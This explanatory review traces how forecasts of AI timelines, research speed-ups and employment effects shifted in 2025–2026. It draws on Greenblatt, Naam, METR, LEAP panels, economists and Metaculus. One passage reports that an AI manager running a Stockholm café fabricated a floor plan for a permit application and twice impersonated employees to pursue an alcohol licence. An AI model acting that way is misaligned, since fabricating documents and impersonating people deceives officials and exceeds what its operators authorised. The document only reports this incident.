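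Both kinds of evidence in the review have weakened since. Lifland's dates moved earlier again in 2026. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI now aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, so Anthropic is no longer the only company with that priority. Anthropic's chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown, which is consistent with FutureSearch's argument, but METR found that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its share offering that it has crossed its own threshold for AI doubling the speed of its progress. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications.

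### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, based his forecast on his experience using AI agents. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025, he said the industry was over-predicting. When Patel asked what would take a decade, he answered, "Actually making it work." The next day he described his timelines as five to ten times more pessimistic than those at a San Francisco AI party, but still optimistic compared with those of people who dismiss AI altogether.

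Two months later he tried newer coding agents and wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." He compared them to a powerful alien tool that someone had handed around. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, treats this as a complete reversal. His opinion of the tools had certainly reversed, but his December remarks are about how programming had changed and contain no new date for AGI. Someone can find agents indispensable for writing code and still think an AI able to do a whole job is ten years away.

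Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, attributes the change mainly to Claude Opus 4.5. In the autumn, sceptics had argued that agents would need some major advance, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. Wiblin saw no progress towards any such advance. He thinks ordinary scaling made agents less likely to make a mistake at each step, until delegating a well-specified task became quicker than doing it oneself.

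Users might experience this as a sudden change because errors compound over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that errs on 1% of steps finishes the task 37% of the time, so checking its work is hardly worth the trouble. At an error rate of 0.2%, it finishes 82% of the time. Experience with agents is therefore good evidence of what they can do today but not of how soon that will change. Real agents can also notice and repair some mistakes, which makes the jump even less predictable.

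The change surprised Wiblin too. He had just finished researching a video on why experts' timelines were getting longer when programmers began to praise the new agents. By July 2026 he accepted most of the evidence of faster progress but put weight on how AI performed in whole jobs. For that he relied on two businesses that the company Andon Labs had handed over to AI managers. In two months, a café in Stockholm had sold about $10,400 of coffee and pastries, and its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. Its AI manager had invented a floor plan for a permit application and twice impersonated employees while trying to get an alcohol licence. A shop in San Francisco had gone from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months.

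Wiblin said that it would be "a really big update" if AI-run businesses began to turn a profit and compete with human managers. That test is clear but noisy, since most new cafés run by people also fail, as he noted, and profit would depend partly on rent and location. Running several shops, some with human managers and some with AI managers, would give better evidence than a single café.

### Greenblatt and the tasks that AI can check

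Greenblatt lengthened his timelines in August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, and when 2026 began he still expected slower progress. He thought progress in 2025 had benefited from easy gains in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and from letting AI spend more money on each task. He gave about a 15% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028.

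By March 2026 he had raised that to just under 30%. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), he explained that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had exceeded his expectations, and that Opus 4.6 had exceeded them again. He also expected companies to use much more computing power for training that year.

The rest of his evidence came from trying to get AI to do very large jobs. He wrote software that coordinates several agents and gave it two programming projects that he thought would each take people 3 to 30 years of work. After an hour or two of instructions from him, the agents did what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work on each project, though the code was poor. On a third task, improving something that experts had already optimised, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They had trouble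 finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

Greenblatt attributed the difference to how easy success is to verify. When it is easy, AI can write its own tests and keep revising until the work passes, so a bad early decision does little lasting damage. He estimated that the 50% time horizon on such tasks was about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. He had previously expected it to be four times longer, which he called a clear error. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, he thought the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

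Greenblatt both ran and judged these informal experiments, and he kept the exact projects private. Epoch's MirrorCode results, in which AI rebuilt programs of thousands of lines, make the general finding more credible. His estimates of how many months of work the AI did are harder to trust, because nobody else can compare the output with a person's.

Greenblatt gave several reasons why AI's success on such tasks should bring full automation closer. One concerned the AI Futures Project's model, which assumes that each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. He believed this was already happening on easily checked software tasks, sooner than he had expected. These are one narrow kind of task, but the assumption previously had hardly any data behind it.

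He also explained why he hadn't moved further. He argued that little AI research is easy to check, since most of it needs either expensive experiments or good judgement about which experiments to run. He thought AI's judgement was poor in many areas and was improving much more slowly than its other abilities. He used "AI R&D parity" for the point at which a company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020, and his median for it was early 2031. Ajeya Cotra's median for a comparable milestone was about a year earlier.

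Greenblatt described these numbers as unstable. In a single week, he had moved his forecast moderately later just by thinking about the question again. Small changes in such forecasts may therefore reflect no new evidence.

### Why he doubted the fourfold gain

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have with no AI. The AI Futures Project used 4 as the upper end for coding uplift. Greenblatt asked what would follow if the fourfold figure were true.

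He defined the claim strictly, taking a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" to mean that Anthropic would be as happy with AI as it would be without AI but with employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he said that believing this would shorten his median for the Automated Coder from four years away to about 1.3, and his median for AI R&D parity from five years to about 2.5. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already further along than he had thought, and little from faster progress afterward.

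Few forecasters have tied a date so explicitly to a measurement. He thought the figure very unlikely, for reasons that don't depend on METR's trial. He had the impression that reasonably informed Anthropic staff who had thought about the question put the true gain closer to 1.5 than to 4. Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey, so outsiders couldn't tell what the respondents thought they were estimating. Someone who would need four times as long to do last week's work by hand isn't necessarily four times as useful, because without AI they would have skipped some of that work.

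He also noticed that Anthropic's own conclusions didn't fit the number. The company had said that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40. Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which raises labour uplift, U, to the power 0.55 to get the speed-up of research, gives a very different answer. He also assumes that research accounts for two-thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs, which staff don't speed up, account for the rest:

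speed-up of progress = ⅔ × U^0.55 + ⅓

| Labour uplift | Origin of the value | Speed-up of research | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's estimate, April 2026 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff, March 2026 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 5.3 | Uplift at which his formula doubles progress | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 12 | Anthropic's staff, October 2026 | 3.92 | 2.95 |
| 40 | Uplift that Anthropic said would double progress | 7.61 | 5.40 |

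By this formula, an uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast. Either Anthropic was using a very different model of its own research, or it did not believe the figure of 4 measured uplift in Greenblatt's sense. The formula is uncertain because Greenblatt considered exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, so a fourfold uplift could make progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast.

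He estimated about 1.55 for Anthropic's staff overall and 1.75 for research engineering alone, both with low confidence. The AI Futures Project later attributed to him an estimate of 1.7 for all research labour.

Field evidence from the 2025 trial also led other forecasters to give less weight to all later self-reports. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd cited METR's finding that developers overrate AI's help, and added that Anthropic's informal survey was skewed towards the people who use AI most. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and mentioned its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

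Greenblatt wanted surveys, preferably run by an outsider, of employees who understood exactly what the question meant and were interested in forecasting. He called the level of uplift an unusually tractable point of disagreement, because a much higher figure would shorten his timelines and he guessed that a much lower one would lengthen the timelines of some people at Anthropic.

### What METR's report did to his forecast

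METR's November report on Anthropic came close to meeting the condition Greenblatt had set. The AI Futures Project inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from the report, which would require an uplift of about 3.7 under Greenblatt's formula. Kwa's simpler version, which leaves out the share of progress due to training runs, puts the required uplift at 2.6. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. According to Rodriguez, he said he had been seriously wrong and called the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years.

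This doesn't show that the staff were right in March, because they were describing a different model. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model were claiming a twelvefold gain, about twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave that figure very little weight because people put little effort into answering the informal polls and because, as Infobae reported, individual gains don't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

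But the self-reports seem to have contained some information. In April, Greenblatt's estimate was the staff's figure divided by about 2.6. Dividing October's figure of 12 by the same number gives 4.6, which in his formula makes progress 1.9 times as fast, close to METR's central estimate of about twice the earlier pace. A forecaster who had kept the discount fixed and followed the trend in the surveys would have been less surprised than he was. However, one guessed discount and two polls conducted differently are weak evidence that this method works.

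The philosopher Toby Ord gave the main reason for forecasters to change their views less. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that, he read Anthropic's scores as showing progress only 1.4 times as fast. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it would account for a 1.32-times speed-up, still slightly above the top of Greenblatt's range. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris replied that test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted. That is a fair answer to Ord, but outsiders would have to trust evidence they can't examine.

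### Naam and the strength of the loop

In September 2026, two months before METR's report, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the whole feedback loop by which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That means a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale that Cunningham and colleagues used, where 1 is the threshold.

Kwa's model has an even weaker loop and still forecasts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, so someone can accept Naam's estimate without changing their date for automation. Naam expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He forecast a rate rather than a date, so he had no median date for new evidence to change.

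Naam's field evidence came from inside the AI companies. OpenAI had published how often its models completed real research tasks without human help, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. The models succeeded on 86% of tasks under 15 minutes. Naam estimated that success fell to 80% at roughly 15 minutes, and July's results were about the same as the average for the first seven months of the year. From scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, he calculated that benchmarks implied an 80% success rate on tasks of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The AI 2027 scenario had also implied about 11 hours by July. These predictions were 16 to 44 times his 15-minute estimate. He also noted that Anthropic said Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of its research tasks, but counted none that AI had completed entirely alone.

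Greenblatt had estimated in the spring that tasks inside AI companies shortened the horizon only two- or threefold. He and Naam disagree partly because he was discussing a 50% success rate and Naam 80%. If models fail 14% of even the shortest tasks, perhaps because the request was unclear, six more points of failure bring success down to 80%, so small differences between tasks can change the 80% horizon a great deal. In his November essay, Naam adjusted for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools, and still got a horizon of only 16 minutes at OpenAI. He put Google's at about 9 minutes.

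By then he calculated that benchmarks overstated task length 33-fold at OpenAI. That gap amounts to only about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. The threat to short timelines is slow growth. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon on OpenAI's tasks should have more than tripled in seven months, but it had barely changed.

Another possible explanation for the flat result is that researchers choose which tasks to give the models. As models improve, researchers may give them vaguer or harder tasks that would still take a person 15 minutes. Developers in a METR trial changed their choice of tasks for similar reasons, which made the trial's results unreliable. Testing each new model on the same set of old research tasks would show whether the horizon has really stopped growing.

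Naam had also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, according to Noahpinion's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* METR's report directly challenges that claim. Naam replied that Anthropic had partly been catching up with its rivals, and cited the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending and other inputs explained much of the faster pace. Their analysis leaves open how much of it came from AI. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is only one of the inputs. METR had most of the evidence needed to separate the others, but the public does not.

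Patel, on whose podcast Karpathy had forecast a decade, replied with the case for short timelines. He argued that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem three years later. On this view, great persistence would uncover many easy improvements that people have missed. The analogy is strongest for the work that Greenblatt found AI could do, which is easy to check. A computer can check a proof, but testing an idea for a better model may require an expensive training run.

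Naam doubted that large numbers of agents would overcome this. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he wrote that the available experiments show extra agents finishing many problems sooner, but with quickly diminishing gains in how hard a problem they can solve. He acknowledged that the data were thin, promised to recalibrate as more arrived, and made predictions about newly released Anthropic data that could prove him wrong.

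He has asked Anthropic to publish monthly figures like OpenAI's. He claims that the gap between benchmarks and research is widening. If the length of real research tasks that Claude completes unaided turned out to be doubling every few months, that claim would be wrong about Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration.

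## Expert panels and crowd forecasts

Greenblatt and Kokotajlo could explain publicly why they had moved their dates, but a panel's median comes with no such explanation. It can shift because a few people near the middle changed their minds for reasons unrelated to field evidence, or because different people answered. To attribute a shift to field evidence, a reader would need to know that respondents answered after the evidence appeared, that the same people had answered the same question before, and why they changed their answers.

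AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, published its latest survey in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, before METR's first trial began. Its results are therefore a baseline and cannot be a response to the field evidence. In the group's previous survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 researchers gave a median date of 2047 for AI outperforming people at every task.

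Forecast dates have tended to get earlier with each survey of this kind, but each survey usually uses a new sample. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, asking the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

### A panel that answers more than once

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, started an expert panel called LEAP in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 members, who receive roughly one survey a month for three years. The panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters, who have an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public answer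 the same questions.

Participants give probabilities or ranges and explain their reasons in writing. The first three surveys, or waves, produced 1.7 million words of written explanations. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between participants and half from each participant's own uncertainty.

The experts' professions explained little of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute compared pairs of expert groups on each question and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists presumably follow labour statistics more closely than AI engineers do and use coding agents less. If labour statistics or experience with coding agents had strongly shaped the forecasts, the two groups should have differed more.

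### What moved in nine months

In its first wave, LEAP asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. LEAP repeated the question in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of participants in both waves.

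| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

All three groups raised their estimates slightly over a period that included the first Remote Labor Index scores and several reports of flat employment. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The expert panel's average probability of AI reaching at least level 8 rose from 63% to 70%, and of at least level 9 from 32% to 35%.

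These figures rule out a general retreat from high expectations, but they can't isolate the effect of any one study. Wave 1 ran from June to August 2025 and METR published its slowdown result in July, so some of the "before" answers came after it. By Wave 8, panellists could also have seen METR's second trial and the coding agents that had changed Karpathy's opinion. A panellist who lowered a forecast because of the Remote Labor Index and then raised it back because of Claude Opus 4.5 would show no change in the data. The institute reported the change without attributing it to particular evidence. LEAP could test a new study's effect by showing it to a random half of the panel before everyone answers.

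### An AGI date with one reading

The AGI question in Wave 8 was new, so despite the title of the institute's post, the answers can't be compared with an earlier LEAP date. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

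The median year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the experts gave it less than an even chance of arriving by then. Multiplying the 50% conditional chance by the median 80% chance of AGI this century gives roughly 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if probability accumulates evenly between 2050 and 2065. These estimates are rough because the two medians may come from different people.

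LEAP's definition is also demanding. One commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the date by years. The AI Futures Project's TED-AI covers virtually all tasks but has no cost limit, and its Automated Coder concerns one occupation at one company, so little of the 20-year gap between LEAP's median and Kokotajlo's reflects direct disagreement about programmers.

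Freelance-work scores are more relevant to this definition than to most others, since they cover many occupations and compare AI with a professional. The cost limit may be the easier part to meet, since the testers' spending cap for Claude Fable 5 was below even the price the median client paid. But the index compares AI with whichever freelancer did the job, not with someone in the top tenth of the profession, and a 41.3% pass rate across all projects is far below 90% in each occupation.

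Wave 8 also included a question about METR's time horizons, which allows a stricter check of the forecasts. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's long-run estimate and much longer than the 131 days it had estimated in January for the period since 2023. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

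The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Mythos's horizon was 1.4 doublings short of that, a gap that would close in about six months at the recent growth rate METR measured, or ten months at the long-run rate. Models would then reach eight hours in late 2026 or early 2027. A forecast of 2030 makes sense only if the forecaster expected growth in horizons to slow abruptly or doubted that METR could measure horizons that long. The superforecasters chose 2028, which still requires a slowdown, and the public chose 2037. In 2025, superforecasters had usually predicted less progress than experts where the two groups differed, so their earlier date here is a change.

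### Forecasts about work

In LEAP's first waves, the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued. A shortfall of that size is compatible with the Yale tracker's finding of flat totals and Stanford's finding that job losses were concentrated among young workers.

In Wave 4, in November and December 2025, the panel was asked about young workers at the 15 largest technology companies. People with no more than a year's experience made up 7% of these companies' new hires, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the share to stay near 7% through 2040, while the median superforecaster expected it to recover to 10%. Some participants blamed AI for the low share, and one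 thought companies could replace juniors with a mix of contractors and AI tools. Others pointed to the wider economy. Economists who study the payroll data disagree about the cause in much the same way.

The difficulty of measuring AI use at work has undermined one of LEAP's tests. In 2025, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a Manifold prediction market on the same question, gives LEAP's nearer forecasts as 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027. The institute had told respondents that the historical figure was 2%, so the 2025 forecast implied a doubling. The researchers who had produced the 2% figure then revised their estimate for November 2024 to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%, which is about what LEAP had forecast for 2025.

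### What economists expected

The most detailed forecasts of AI's effect on the economy come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and participants took eight hours on average to complete it. Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts, about 3%, finished it. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers because younger and European economists had been more likely to take part.

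Respondents first judged how capable AI would be in 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the "moderate" one, it can do almost all those that take five days, and in the "rapid" one, it surpasses every freelance software engineer, paralegal and clerical worker. Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14%. Superforecasters were more cautious, giving the slow scenario 45%. These estimates are the closest either project comes to forecasting freelance automation, but they concern software, a minor part of the Remote Labor Index, and even the slow scenario assumes substantial ability. LEAP's panel had earlier given 28% to a slow scenario and 23% to a rapid one, but it was predicting what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, which is not quite the same as the scenario's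 probability.

Economists then forecast the economy twice, once as they really expected it to be and once on the assumption of rapid progress.

| Measure for the United States | Recent level | 2030, expected | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, expected | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, five-year average | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
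| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The expected growth of 2.5% is higher than most official forecasts but barely above the recent rate, even though the economists thought moderate or rapid progress was more likely than not. Karger and colleagues calculated that rapid progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050, roughly half of the total fall in participation. Even with rapid progress, the economists expected white-collar occupations to keep their share of the labour force, at around 20%.

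The economists most often gave slow and uneven adoption as their reason for expecting modest growth, and they supported it with the histories of electrification, cars and personal computers. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population. Their caution seems to rest on older technologies at least as much as on anything measured in 2025. Karger and colleagues themselves discussed the Stanford, Danish and Yale studies and thought the evidence was mixed.

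Tom Cunningham of METR had argued that economists disagree about AI's effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues found instead that most of the variation in long-run forecasts came from differing views of what very capable AI would do to the economy. As the table shows, evidence about capability could therefore change these forecasts only a little. If a trial or a benchmark had convinced the median economist that rapid progress was certain, the growth forecast for 2030 would have risen by 0.8 percentage points, and AI company staff who expected much faster growth would still have disagreed. Evidence about adoption and hiring could change these forecasts more.

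A press article on the survey's subject, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), reported that most economists still saw little sign of disruption in the job market but had begun to take seriously the idea that it could come soon.

### Metaculus on jobs

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, publishes its employment forecasts with some of the forecasters' reasons. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reported that, at the hub's launch, the crowd expected total American employment to fall by about 3% by 2035, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth of about 3%. By 18 October 2026, the median forecast in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* was a 1% rise by 2027, a 0.5% fall by 2030 and a 4% fall by 2035.

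The one-point worsening is slight, and a few participants could account for it. According to Metaculus, half of the hub's questions have 27 or fewer active forecasters.

At launch, forecasters expected employment to fall 17.2% by 2035 in the most exposed occupations and grow 4.6% in the least exposed, with software developers among those facing the largest declines. One forecaster, Patrick Molgaard, expected displacement to lag behind AI's abilities, citing photographic process workers, who took five years to lose half their jobs even though their technology was already more or less obsolete. Their jobs declined by about 13% a year, whereas a 17.2% fall over a decade is about 2% a year, so the crowd expected even the most exposed occupations to decline far more slowly.

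Another forecaster expected small effects by 2027 because of both limited technology and slow adoption, and was very uncertain about later years. Molgaard also doubted that AI had directly caused most of the job losses attributed to it, such as layoffs at technology companies. Here Molgaard was clearly discounting evidence, but it was evidence of a large impact.

On Metaculus, field evidence had its best-documented influence on the choice of questions. The organisers focused on recent graduates and entry-level workers partly because of the Stanford study, and they modelled one question on the kind of occupational-mix measure that the Yale tracker uses. The crowd then forecast that unemployment among new graduates would double from 6% to 12% by 2035, but nobody can tell from the median how much the Stanford study influenced people's answers.

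### Metaculus on general AI

Metaculus's two best-known AI questions have a longer history, and their medians moved in different directions. One, with about 1,800 forecasters in July 2026, asks when "weakly general AI" will become publicly known. The other, with about 1,900, asks when someone will announce the "first general AI system".

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | Months away | First general AI | Months away |
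|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 | July 2032 | 83 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | 24 | June 2033 | 91 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 | October 2032 | 75 |

A median forecast can move later without any bad news. If forecasters think an event is equally likely in every future month, each month that passes without it pushes their median back by a month. In the eleven months between the first and last rows, the weakly general date moved back 16 months, five more than this effect would explain. The date for the first general system moved back only three months, so the crowd had become more optimistic about it.

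The later dates forecast in November 2025 may reflect the mood after METR's first trial and the low freelance scores, and the partial return to earlier dates may reflect the arrival of better coding agents. But the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which had disappointed Greenblatt, could explain the later dates equally well, and a median doesn't show forecasters' reasons.

The rules for settling the questions also have little to do with field evidence. For weakly general AI, a single system must pass a text-based Turing test of the kind once set for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that last ran in 2019. It must also answer questions that depend on the meaning of a pronoun, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. None of these requirements depends on whether programmers work faster. The date could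 slip because no one arranges the tests, even if AI could pass them.

The other question requires AI to pass a harder, two-hour Turing test, score highly on a broad knowledge test and on programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car with a robot. AI might do most office work without meeting the last condition, or meet all four while employment figures stayed flat, so these dates shouldn't be read as forecasts of economic impact. A forecaster could still treat a disappointing trial result as a sign of slow progress in general, but the link is weak.

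In January 2026, a public forecasting exercise asked directly about coding uplift, alongside benchmarks and revenue. The revenue result has been clear, with the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripling by August. There is still no agreed result for checking the uplift forecasts, because METR reported a month after the exercise that its second trial was unreliable, and its later surveys and pilot experiment measured different things.

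### Caution and the record

Panels have repeatedly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute found in 2025 that both experts and superforecasters had predicted too little progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which graded 38 forecasts made in 2022 on AI and other risks, found that superforecasters and subject experts had performed about equally well overall, so there is no clear reason to prefer one group's view to the other's.

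LEAP has added to this record.

| Question | Median expert forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| Best score on FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3, by 2030 | 75% | 97.6% on the harder Tier 4 in September 2026 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The first result, by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, already equalled the experts' forecast for the end of 2030. But a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 14% meant about two solved and 33% meant five. The four leading models had earlier solved one problem each, three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those AI systems had already solved, a smaller advance than the percentages suggest.

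LEAP's experts more clearly underestimated AI progress on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might occupy a mathematics PhD student for days. Only 23% of them expected AI to saturate Tiers 1–3 by 2030. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that Epoch AI declared the hardest tier saturated in September 2026, after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version.

These misses are a good reason to move LEAP's eight-hour horizon date earlier, but a weaker reason to distrust its employment forecasts, because a panel can underestimate test scores and still be right that employers will respond slowly. Cautious forecasts have also beaten confident ones in some cases. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but in October 2025 the best agent completed only six of 240 freelance projects.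 In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The panel's forecast of slow growth in white-collar jobs by 2030 covers almost the same period, and employment data do not yet show which forecast is right.
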